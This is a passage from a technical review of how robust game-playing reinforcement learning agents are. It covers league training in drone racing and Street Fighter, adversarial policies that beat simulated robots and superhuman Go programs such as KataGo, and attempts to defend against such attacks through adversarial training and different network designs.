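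The researchers compared this league with fictitious self-play, which used only past versions. In 64,000 simulated four-drone races with mixed opponents, drones trained by self-play flew about 80% of the race distance on average before finishing or crashing. The league policy had the highest completion rate of any method and was faster than the self-play policy, with an average lap of 4.96 seconds compared with 5.06. Policies trained alone were fastest, at 4.93 seconds, and finished first most often, but they crashed in most races.

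The opponents in this test came from the five training methods under comparison, two of which had also supplied the league's fixed policies. The league policy had trained against opponents of the same kinds, an advantage self-play lacked. When each policy raced copies of itself, league training and self-play did about equally well with four drones, the number used in training. The league policy did better with more drones, though its completion rate fell to 56% with eight.

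Results against familiar opponents can be misleading. The four agents that learned together almost never collided with one another because they had settled on different paths around the track. When each raced against copies of itself, the completion rate dropped to about 60%.

Geles and colleagues also raced real drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion whom the policy had not raced before. In five one-against-one races, the policy finished every time, while Schaepper completed 53% of the distance on average. In four races against three drones, he averaged 58% and the drones averaged 92%. This is evidence that the policy generalises to a skilled human opponent, but it comes from only nine races, in which he was usually trailing and trying to catch up. The drones also received exact positions from a motion-capture system, while he flew by video. None of the opponents, human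 or simulated, had trained specifically to make the policy crash.

Training took about 27 hours on one consumer graphics processor. Racing a drone around a known track is a much smaller problem than StarCraft, so the difference in compute is weak evidence of how efficient the two leagues are.

### A new exploiter in Street Fighter

*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested league agents against exploiters trained after the league had finished. The tests used the fighting game *Street Fighter II*, with both players controlling Ryu. A chapter of Ding's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), appears to present the same tests.

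The researchers compared five ways to train agents without recordings of human play. For the exploiter test, they froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained a new opponent against it until the opponent stopped improving. Because both players have the same character, an unexploitable agent should hold any opponent to about 50%. Each cell gives results for the agent on the left of the screen, then for the one on the right.

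| Training method | Training steps (millions) | Elo | New exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent learners | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two learners at different speeds | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Policy-space response oracles | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

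The league produced by far the strongest left-side agent. Its Elo rating implies that it would beat the independent learners' best right-side agent about 95% of the time. But a new exploiter beat it 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the independent learners' left-side agent, and that difference is within the variation between runs. The population methods' starting policy, trained only against the game's built-in opponent, lost to new exploiters 99% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that training against other learners helped, but the improvement is small.

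This weakness did not show up in the results inside the league. At one stage of training, the current left-side main agent beat every right-side player in the league except the current right-side main agent. The league's own main exploiters had found ways to beat earlier main agents. The current left-side agent had learned to beat those exploiters, but its successors still lost to a new exploiter.

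Human players also beat the agents fairly consistently by staying in a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moment, although the agents blocked some attacks.

This is strong evidence against these agents but weaker evidence against leagues in general. Neither of the best league agents was superhuman, and the right-side one was rated 1503, below the 1541 of the game's built-in opponent. The league used more training than the other methods but very little compared with AlphaStar, and it lacked the human games that had greatly helped AlphaStar's agents and exploiters. A larger league might have left fewer weaknesses. The win rates also don't show whether the league's weaknesses took longer to find.

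### A resource-sharing game

*Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a similar test in a game where most players cooperate. At each of 100 steps, six agents choose whether to claim one unit of a resource. A single claimant takes the whole unit. If several agents claim it, a fraction $c$ is lost and they share the rest equally. If nobody claims it, it goes to the agent that has received the least. The cooperating agents try to share fairly, but some of the others may claim only for themselves.

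If one selfish agent claims, a cooperator can punish it by claiming too. With $c = 0.5$, each then receives 0.25 of a unit, whereas the selfish agent would otherwise have received the whole unit. With $c = 0.9$, each receives only 0.05, so the punishment is severe but earns the cooperator almost nothing.

Savcı trained one set of cooperators against a fixed opponent that always claimed, and another against a league of past best responses, similar to policy-space response oracles. He then froze the cooperators and trained a new selfish agent against them. The table gives the selfish agent's share of the resource divided by a fair share, so 1 is fair and 6 means the agent took everything. The last column comes from a separate set of league runs.

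| $c$ | Fixed-opponent training, new best responder | League training, new best responder | League training, opponent that always claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.90 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 2.03 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 0.7 | 2.06 | 1.51 | 2.29 |
| 0.9 | 2.24 | 1.20 | 3.93 |

League training cut the new best responder's payoff from 1.90–2.24 to 1.20–1.51. This agent was not in the league, so the improvement extended beyond the opponents used in training. However, a league may not have been necessary, because the important difference was that the opponents adapted. At the two lower values of $c$, training against one opponent that learned at the same time worked about as well as training against four.

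The protection also weakened in larger groups. When Savcı placed the same policy in teams of 24 with $c = 0.9$, a lone selfish agent took 8.8 times its fair share, or about 37% of the resource. One agent's behaviour was harder to notice among so many, so the cooperators responded too late.

Even with six agents, the cooperators were more exploitable than the trained best responder's results suggested. The best responder had learned to avoid punishment by waiting, and claimed mainly in the last quarter of the game, when the cooperators had little time left to respond. Training had missed one of the simplest strategies in the game, which is to claim at every step and ignore punishment. An opponent using that strategy did much better when $c$ was high. At $c = 0.9$ it took 3.93 times its fair share, about two-thirds of the resource, while the trained best responder took only a fifth.

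## Adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs, 2020 to 2023

The league-trained *Street Fighter* agents that lost to new exploiters were not superhuman, so a much stronger program might lack such weaknesses. There was some reason to hope so, because in self-play an agent's opponent improves along with it and punishes its mistakes, and idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium. Two overlapping groups of researchers tested this, first on simulated robots and then on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

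### Simulated robots

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked agents that controlled humanoid bodies in a physics simulator. The games included a penalty shoot-out, sumo wrestling and You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Another group had trained the agents by self-play against random earlier versions of their opponents, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps.

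Gleave and colleagues froze one agent, the victim, and trained a new opponent against it by standard reinforcement learning. This adversary could observe the victim's actions but had no access to its network. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's total, in about eight hours on four processor cores.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of its games as the blocker, while the ordinary blocker won 47%. The adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without any contact. To find out why, the researchers hid the opponent's position from the runner by replacing it with fixed, typical values.

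| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins when the runner can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against the ordinary blocker but was almost completely protected from the adversary, so the adversary had been winning because of what the runner saw. Strange behavior alone was not enough, since a blocker that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of its games.

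The attack worked less well in sumo, where a player who falls over loses immediately. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and one victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against the other two victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did. It did much worse when both wrestlers had four-legged bodies. A four-legged opponent has fewer joints to observe, so Gleave and colleagues see this as evidence that a victim is more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of its input, though a four-legged wrestler is presumably also harder to topple.

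Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. When the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runner, a new adversary won at least as often as the first had against the original runner. It used a different method, lying where the runner would trip over it. The retraining had apparently fixed only the original confusion. The runner had also forgotten how to play against the ordinary blocker, which the researchers partly remedied by training it against both opponents.

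Gleave told MIT Technology Review that researchers were not evaluating such policies comprehensively enough. But these victims played well below human level, so attacks on them couldn't show whether superhuman agents are robust. Wang, Gleave and colleagues also note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that an adversary in these games can often win by causing small changes in the victim's actions. A runner can lose its balance in an instant, whereas a Go program has to choose a bad move to lose.

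### Training an attacker against KataGo

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Like AlphaZero, it combines tree search with a neural network. The researchers estimate that the version they attacked plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human when it uses more than 128 search steps, or visits, per move.

The adversary trained on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, a method that "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" calls victim-play. It learned only from positions in which it was the player to move, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

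The adversary also searched before each move. In ordinary self-play, a program's search uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies. The adversary was playing a different program, so whenever its search reached KataGo's turn, it ran KataGo's network and drew a move from the resulting probabilities. This treats KataGo as if it didn't search. A more accurate version ran KataGo's full search at each of these points, but that multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits. Timbers and colleagues had trained their Go exploiter in a similar way.

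The attack requires what Wang and colleagues call gray-box access, which means the attacker can run the victim's network on any position but cannot read its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has at least this much access.

Like Timbers and colleagues' unsuccessful chess exploiter, the adversary started with an untrained network, and at first it lost almost every game. It could still learn from these losses because it was trained with KataGo's method, which also teaches the network to predict things such as the opponent's next move and who will control each point. The researchers also used a curriculum in which the adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one when its win rate passed a threshold. For the second of the two attacks below, they then increased the strongest version's search step by step, up to 131,072 visits per move.

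The researchers wanted an adversary that took little compute to train and that beat KataGo while losing to players KataGo could beat. A high win rate alone would not have counted as success, because KataGo doesn't play perfectly and the researchers could in principle have beaten it by training a better Go program.

### The passing attack

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules used here, players score a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point in areas that border only their own stones.

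The first adversary secured one corner and left stones scattered across the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. Human players would treat those stones as lost. KataGo, playing without search, then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. The adversary scored for its corner, but KataGo got nothing for the empty areas around the scattered stones, because those areas bordered both colours.

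This adversary won 99.9% of its games. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move, its network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, although KataGo was one move away from losing by 86. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimate that training KataGo took at least 15,881 V100 days, so the adversary used about 0.13% as much compute.

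Critics objected that the attack depended on a technicality. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* argued that KataGo would have won under the rules people use, and its developers had probably not designed it for the technical computer rules. The commenter later said the situation was less clear-cut than it had first appeared.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on and was set to follow. KataGo trains under several sets of rules, and its network receives the current rules as an input. The rules used in these games were at least as common in training as any other set. KataGo also has optional features that make it pass more like a person, but the researchers had turned them off.

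This reply shows that KataGo made a real mistake, but the mistake reveals little about how well it judges ordinary fights over stones. The attack's more serious limitation was that a little search defeated it. When KataGo used eight visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. A version of the adversary that simulated KataGo's search won 88% of games at eight visits but only 8% at sixteen.

The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside its own permanently secure territory. *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, says they did this to stop later adversaries from getting stuck on the same trick. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version, which was about as strong as the original in normal play.

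However, the patch created a new weakness. In some Go standoffs, whoever moves first loses stones. Both players should pass, but the patched program had to move. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs and consistently beat the patched version, but lost to the original.

### The cyclic attack

Training against the patched version also produced a much more powerful attack that did not depend on passing. The adversary first places a small group of stones that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with a closed ring of stones. Over the next hundred or so moves, the adversary places stones around the outside of the ring, trapping it between them and the group inside. The adversary then fills the empty points next to the ring until it can capture the whole ring.

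KataGo could usually prevent this by connecting the ring to another of its groups or by capturing some of the encircling stones. Instead, it often plays elsewhere until it is too late. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo had until move 189 to save the ring, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. KataGo typically predicts a win with more than 99% confidence for most of the game, and often changes its prediction only one move before the capture.

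The adversary usually wins by a wide margin if it captures the ring. The website's *Cyclic attack* page lists ten sample games against the patched version with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight by between 47.5 and 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. It gives up most of the board to set the trap, so it loses badly when the trap fails.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that Go programs misjudge groups that loop around and connect to themselves, which are normally very rare. Wang and colleagues tested this with pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. The change did not affect who was winning or which move was best, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently, which is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error.

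The table shows the adversary's results against the original, unpatched KataGo. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The last two rates come from only 50 games each, so the true rate for ten million visits could be below 60% or above 80%.

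More search does help KataGo. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had played the losing move. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. But the final adversary, which had trained against more search, set traps that were harder to detect. When it beat KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 when an earlier adversary beat KataGo with 1,600 visits. The researchers also tested KataGo with a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with one million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

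This attack took far more compute than the first, about 2,223 days on one V100 GPU, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. Much of the compute went to running KataGo's search during training. The adversary played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo had, and its network needed about a fiftieth as much computation per position.

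### Amateurs, experts and other programs

Both adversaries play Go badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. *Human games*, also on the website, lists wins over the passing adversary by 253.5 and 314.5 points. The team then let the public play the cyclic adversary on the Go server KGS for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of a person's, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much.

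KataGo can beat professionals, professionals can beat novices, and novices can beat an adversary that beats KataGo. The spinning-top account of games predicts that such cycles become rarer as players become more skilled. This cycle includes both one of the strongest players in the world and a player near the bottom.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo that the team had not built. He also won when he let it start with nine extra stones, with which a human professional would almost never lose. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against the Go programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

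The trained adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which is still notable for a novice-level player against superhuman programs. Its search predicted KataGo's moves, so it repeatedly mispredicted what these other programs would play. A person could see how each program was responding and adjust the trap. The programs evidently share a weakness, but exploiting it takes somewhat different play against each one, so an attack's low success rate on a new program does not show that the program lacks the weakness.

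Pelrine's success also shows that the adversary had found a general strategy that people could understand and apply. He could not have reproduced the attack against different programs and with extra stones on the board if it had depended on an exact sequence of moves.

### Average and worst-case strength

These results show the difference between average and worst-case strength more clearly than the poker matches had. KataGo was stronger than the best human players in ordinary play, yet it lost almost every game to an opponent that a beginner could beat. Self-play could not reliably expose the problem because KataGo seldom produced these rings when playing itself and misjudged them when they appeared.

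Go enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did. Most of those users were probably trying to learn good moves from KataGo and had little reason to spend hundreds of games on bad ones. A trained adversary is rewarded only for winning, regardless of whether its moves would normally be considered good.

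Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. They suggest that policy-space response oracles or a league like AlphaStar's might produce more robust agents than self-play but would require more computation. They tested neither. Wu began adding positions from the cyclic attack to KataGo's training in December 2022. *Early adversarial training*, on the project's website, describes the result as a partial success.

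### Searching for positions instead of opponents

Such mistakes can also be found without training an adversary. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) describe MADRID, which searches for starting positions that a finished agent handles badly, in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*. They tested it on TiZero, an agent for simulated eleven-a-side football (soccer) that had trained for 45 days on a large computer system and clearly outperformed earlier methods.

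MADRID compares TiZero with reference policies, which can be weaker. In the tests, these were 48 versions saved during TiZero's training and three simple bots built into the game. From a given position $\theta$, let $V_\theta(A, B)$ be policy $A$'s average result against policy $B$, where scoring the first goal counts as 1, conceding it as −1 and no goal as 0. If $T$ is TiZero and $R$ a reference policy, MADRID looks for positions with a high value of

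$$V_\theta(R, T) - V_\theta(T, T).$$

This is an estimate of regret, the amount by which TiZero falls short of the best possible play. If the reference policy always scores from a position where TiZero and its copy never score against each other, the estimate is 1. If TiZero instead always concedes to its copy from that position, the estimate is 2. Like a trained exploiter's winnings, the true value is only a lower bound, here on TiZero's regret.

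The search divides the pitch into 160 cells and sorts positions by which cell the ball is in. For each cell and each reference policy, it stores the position with the highest estimated regret so far. It repeatedly picks a stored position, moves the ball and players slightly at random and plays from there for 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match. If the new position has a higher estimated regret than the one stored for its cell, it replaces it. Keeping the cells separate lets the search find mistakes all over the pitch instead of many examples of one mistake.

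TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies from random positions, but they scored against it about 70% of the time from the positions that MADRID found. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal and tried to score from narrow angles. Its players always sprinted, and its defenders tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an opponent could walk past three of them and score. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), which includes a chapter on MADRID, says that nobody had noticed several of these weaknesses before.

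The method takes much less computation than training an adversary with tree search, and it needs no access to the agent's network. But it can place the players anywhere, whereas KataGo's adversary had to build its trap from an empty board while KataGo was trying to win. Some of the football positions might never occur in a match, so the 70% scoring rate does not measure how often an opponent could beat TiZero from the normal kick-off. Each regret estimate is also an average of only four attempts, so keeping the highest estimates will tend to include some that were high by chance. Of the weaknesses found in TiZero, the slow walk past the defenders is the most likely to matter in a real match, because an opponent can choose to walk. Samvelyan and colleagues left retraining TiZero on the positions to future work.

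## Training Go programs against their attackers, from 2022

Gleave and colleagues' simulated runner learned to beat one adversary and then lost to a new one. The runner may have practised against too few kinds of attack. If so, training against many opponents might protect an agent from attackers it has never met. Czempin and Gleave tested this idea in two small games in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022). A larger project then tried three defences on superhuman or nearly superhuman Go programs. Both groups judged each defence by training new attackers against the finished agent.

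### Many opponents at once

Czempin and Gleave trained one agent, the protagonist, against a fixed number of opponents. The opponents had the same network design and goal, and differed only in their random seeds. Every agent trained for 25 million steps, so a protagonist with 80 opponents took 81 times as much computation as self-play. The researchers then froze the protagonist and trained adversaries against it for up to 50 million steps.

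One game was a version of laser tag in which a player loses a point whenever the opponent scores one. Against agents from ordinary self-play, adversaries pulled ahead after fewer than 15 million steps on average. They took almost twice as long against protagonists that had trained with 80 opponents. Those protagonists had trained for 2 billion extra steps, which delayed the adversaries by about 15 million steps. Adversaries that kept training eventually beat these protagonists too.

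The adversaries trained against the self-play agents got worse on average after about 20 million steps, so self-play looked like the safer method by the end of the test. Czempin and Gleave suspect that this training was unstable. The self-play agents also varied widely, and some were hard to attack.

In the other game, Simple Push, an aggressor tries to get closer than a defender to one of two landmarks, but only the defender knows which landmark counts. At first no adversary could outperform the ordinary players. The researchers then let each player send one of 50 symbols to the other. The symbols had no effect on the game, and the best policy was to ignore them. But with this channel, adversaries playing as the defender scored almost twice as much as an ordinary defender. Players that observe more are apparently easier to attack, as Gleave and colleagues had argued from their wrestling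 experiments.

In Simple Push, two opponents were enough, and sixteen worked no better. New adversaries needed at least as much training as the protagonist to outperform it, and even with twice as much they won only narrowly. Czempin and Gleave think the results differ between the games because Simple Push allows fewer broad strategies. They leave open how many opponents a complex game would need.

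### Three definitions of robustness

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) chose Go because it seemed a favourable setting for building a robust program. The best programs far outplay people, an attacker can make only legal moves, and in a zero-sum game playing well does not conflict with playing safely. The team also had a clear initial target in the cyclic attack, in which KataGo surrounds a small group of stones and then loses the whole ring, a mistake that a novice can quickly learn to avoid.

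A program is *human-robust* if it never loses through a blunder a person would have avoided. To make this precise, the researchers imagine an all-knowing observer who may hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do much better. Losing to an opponent that plays better Go does not count against it.

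*Training-compute robustness* is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. For a program $\pi$ and a level $p$, it is

$$C_p(\pi) = \min_a\,\{\text{compute to train } a : \Pr[a \text{ beats } \pi] \ge 1-p\},$$

where the attacker $a$ may use no more computation per move than $\pi$ does. Nobody can check every way of training an attacker, so any successful attack gives only an upper limit. The program's own training cost is also an upper limit when $p$ is one half, since repeating its training would produce an equal that wins half the games.

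*Inference-compute robustness* is the rate at which a program's results against an attacker improve as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this rate with how quickly the program improves against a copy of itself that uses a fixed amount of search. If the program needs more search to beat the attacker than to beat the copy, the extra search is not fixing the mistake efficiently.

### Hand-made positions

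David Wu had already begun to defend KataGo by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions he had written by hand to resemble the cyclic attack. He added more as Go players found new versions online, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, KataGo won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original attacker without search, according to *Early adversarial training*.

The researchers then fine-tuned the attacker by training it further against the defended network. The table gives the results for successive networks. The last column compares the attacker's total training, including what it inherited from earlier attackers, with KataGo's.

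| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of KataGo's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| | | 100,000 | 17.5% | |
| December 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% | |
| | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
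| | | 65,536 | 56% | |

The 10% for the original attack is lower than Wang and colleagues' figure of 14% because Tseng and colleagues estimate that training KataGo took more compute. They also report that fine-tuning raised the cyclic attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence. They don't say how many positions KataGo searched per move when the attacker won 92% of games, but the table suggests it was fewer than 4,096.

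The defence did change the attack. The attacker that beat the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, while the original attacker had varied it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training on the hand-made positions had stopped many versions of the attack from working and left a narrower set that still did. Pelrine, the team's Go expert, needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce this attack without a computer's help against KataGo with 512 visits. In the game where it worked, his final threat against the ring also threatened to capture other stones, which may have hidden its purpose.

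The researchers found the gift attack by taking an early version of the original attacker, saved before it had learned the cyclic attack, and training it against the December 2023 network. The attacker learned to set up positions where KataGo needlessly adds a second stone to one that is already lost. The attacker captures both, and KataGo cannot immediately take one stone back because this would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. The lost move lets the attacker save a group that should have died. A person could avoid the loss by not offering the stones.

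More search protects KataGo from the gift attack, and the attack's win rate falls sharply above 1,024 visits. The damage follows the gift by a small, fixed number of moves, so a somewhat deeper search finds it, while in a cyclic attack the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture. Pelrine could reproduce the gift attack only when KataGo used a single visit. His attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed, according to *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website.

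Wu later found that older KataGo networks also misevaluated the gift positions, so the defence probably did not create this weakness, unlike the earlier patch against passing, which had created a new one.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0% in 200 games. The researchers then fine-tuned their May 2023 attacker again, against the May 2024 network. It learned to build a larger, longer ring and won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Its results were still improving when they stopped training to save computation.

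This attack also worked against older networks. At 65,536 visits it beat the December 2023 network in 35% of games, more often than the attacker trained against that network. The larger ring was evidently an old weakness that neither the previous attackers nor Wu's positions had covered. Pelrine reproduced the attack on his third attempt, against the December network with 4,096 visits.

The compute needed to train an attacker did not rise steadily as KataGo received more adversarial training. The attacker for the December 2023 network needed 1,098 V100 GPU-days of fine-tuning. From the same starting point, the attacker for the May 2024 network needed only 293, although that network had received more adversarial training. Tseng and colleagues guess that the December attacker trained against an unnecessarily long series of practice opponents and happened to settle on a version of the attack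 that was hard to improve. The compute needed for a single attack is therefore a poor measure of how much a defence has achieved.

They attacked no KataGo network later than May 2024, when the project also began releasing a larger and stronger design that they left untested.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions can cover only the versions of an attack that somebody has thought of. Tseng and colleagues next tried to automate the process. They started with the undefended 2022 network and the original cyclic attacker and repeated two steps nine times:

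1. Train KataGo until its results against the latest attacker stop improving. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.
2. Fine-tune the attacker against the new KataGo, until it wins most games at a chosen number of visits or reaches a limit on computation.

KataGo quickly learned to beat each new attacker in more than 95% of games with 256 visits, but it rarely reached 100%, even though the attackers played badly apart from their exploits. It also kept beating every earlier attacker, probably because its training data still included games from all the previous rounds. The process therefore did not cycle as simple self-play does in rock-paper-scissors, but each new attacker found a different weakness.

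The researchers tested the ninth defender against the attacker trained in the ninth round, which it had never faced in training. They also trained two new attackers without using any of the intermediate defenders. One began from the early, non-cyclic version of the original attacker and the other from the finished, cyclic version. The table gives the attackers' win rates at different levels of search, with the undefended 2022 network for comparison.

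| Opponent of the final defender | Share of the defender's compute | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round attacker | 26% | | 59% | 42% |
| New attacker, early start | 5% | 81% | 4% | |
| New attacker, cyclic start | 9% | 91% | 5% | |
| KataGo 2022, with equal visits | 77% | | 66% | |

The final defender was not human-robust, even with far more search than it needed to outplay any person, because an attacker won 42% of its games using a poor strategy with one trap. An amateur could have escaped the trap by capturing the group inside the ring. Under the strict formula, the 42% win rate alone is not evidence of exploitability, since an equal opponent would win about half its games. An ordinary copy of the 2022 network did better than the ninth-round attacker at 4,096 visits, because the defensive training had made KataGo slightly weaker at normal Go.

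The results of the two new attackers are more favourable to the defence, which made it harder to find an attack that works against deep search. The attackers did well when the defended network used 512 visits but almost always lost when it used 4,096, and their training stalled. The original attacker, by contrast, had generalised rapidly to deeper search after learning to beat the undefended network.

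Nobody knows how much harder this training makes it to find a successful attack. The original attacker made little progress for the equivalent of a few hundred V100 days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked at high visits, so an attacker that has stalled might also improve suddenly later. The ninth-round attacker's success shows that a successful attack existed, and that attacker had trained against no more than 512 visits.

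A defence can also look robust because the attacker testing it is weak. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the defenders they had trained against, but the ninth-round attacker beat all three of those defenders. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck improving the first method that partly worked. Starting from a better Go player did not help in another run, where an attacker that began as a copy of the strong 2022 network made no progress in 50 million steps.

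Every attacker from the nine rounds used a ring, as did the new attacker that had started before the cyclic attack emerged. The first group varied the ring's size and position and the shape of the stones inside it. The new attacker built long rings joined by pairs of stones that are normally hard to separate, then threatened to split one pair. The defender joined them and lost the entire ring. A person who understood one of these attacks could stop the others, but KataGo had to learn each variation almost separately.

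Programs with separate defences still shared some of the same weakness, so attacks carried over between them. The ninth-round attacker beat the December 2023 network, which Wu had defended with hand-made positions, in 36% of games at 4,096 visits.

### Changing the network

Another explanation was that the network's design made rings hard to recognise. KataGo and the other affected programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points and build up a view of the whole board over many layers. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large groups.

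Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and can relate any two patches directly. They trained the new program from scratch on its own games. *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, reports that the program won two of three games against professionals. The researchers estimate that it becomes superhuman at 65,536 visits.

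Without further training, the original attacker beat this program in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also won with a cyclic attack at that level of search, and found it easier than reproducing the attacks on KataGo.

These wins show that convolution is not a necessary cause. The transformer program made the same error in an 11-by-11 position that Black was winning, even though a board this small should have made the whole position easier to take in. With 512 visits, it gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When the researchers moved one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, correctly favoring Black. The researchers do not rule out that a much deeper network would avoid the mistake.

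Self-play is the most likely remaining cause, though a general limitation of deep learning is also possible. Self-play is more plausible because two programs with different designs both failed to learn the same complicated opening from it, a weakness separate from the cyclic attacks. Early versions of KataGo handled the opening badly until Wu added positions from it to the program's training. The new program trained without those positions and developed a similar weakness, and the professional Ryan Li won the first of his two games against it by playing that opening.

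Fine-tuning the attacker against the transformer took 409 V100 days, compared with 563 for training the transformer itself. Including its earlier training, the attacker took more than four times as much compute to train as the transformer. But the transformer had received very little training by KataGo's standards. It became vulnerable early, and further training did not make it safer. A small convolutional program trained in the same way was also highly vulnerable to the new attacker, so the attack did not depend on anything specific to transformers.

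A hybrid design may help more. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. It played more strongly than the ordinary network and significantly reduced the cyclic attack's average success rate, which had been 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable, and note that the test used a set of cyclic positions from Wang and colleagues' work. KataGo had also done well against old attacks before losing to a fine-tuned one, so the result doesn't show how the hybrid would do against an attacker trained to beat it. The hybrid also learned from existing games by people and convolutional programs rather than from self-play, so it doesn't directly test whether self-play causes the problem.

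### Two readings of the Go results

Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers currently have the advantage. None of the defences withstood every new attacker, and most of the attacks that worked reliably were versions of one the researchers already understood. This suggests that KataGo learned to recognise examples of the danger without learning the general rule that a ring of stones can be captured. The strongest evidence is that people, unlike KataGo, can stop all the variations after one explanation.

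The same experiments also give some reason for optimism. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 5,114 V100 days, about 18 times the 282 needed to train KataGo to defend against them. Several attacks also lost most of their effectiveness when KataGo searched more deeply. The researchers therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program fully robust, and that the way to get there is to reduce the compute needed to find attacks. They also suggest, but did not test, policy-space response oracles or DeepNash's method, which might find and remove such weaknesses during ordinary training, and defences that keep updating while an attacker is learning.

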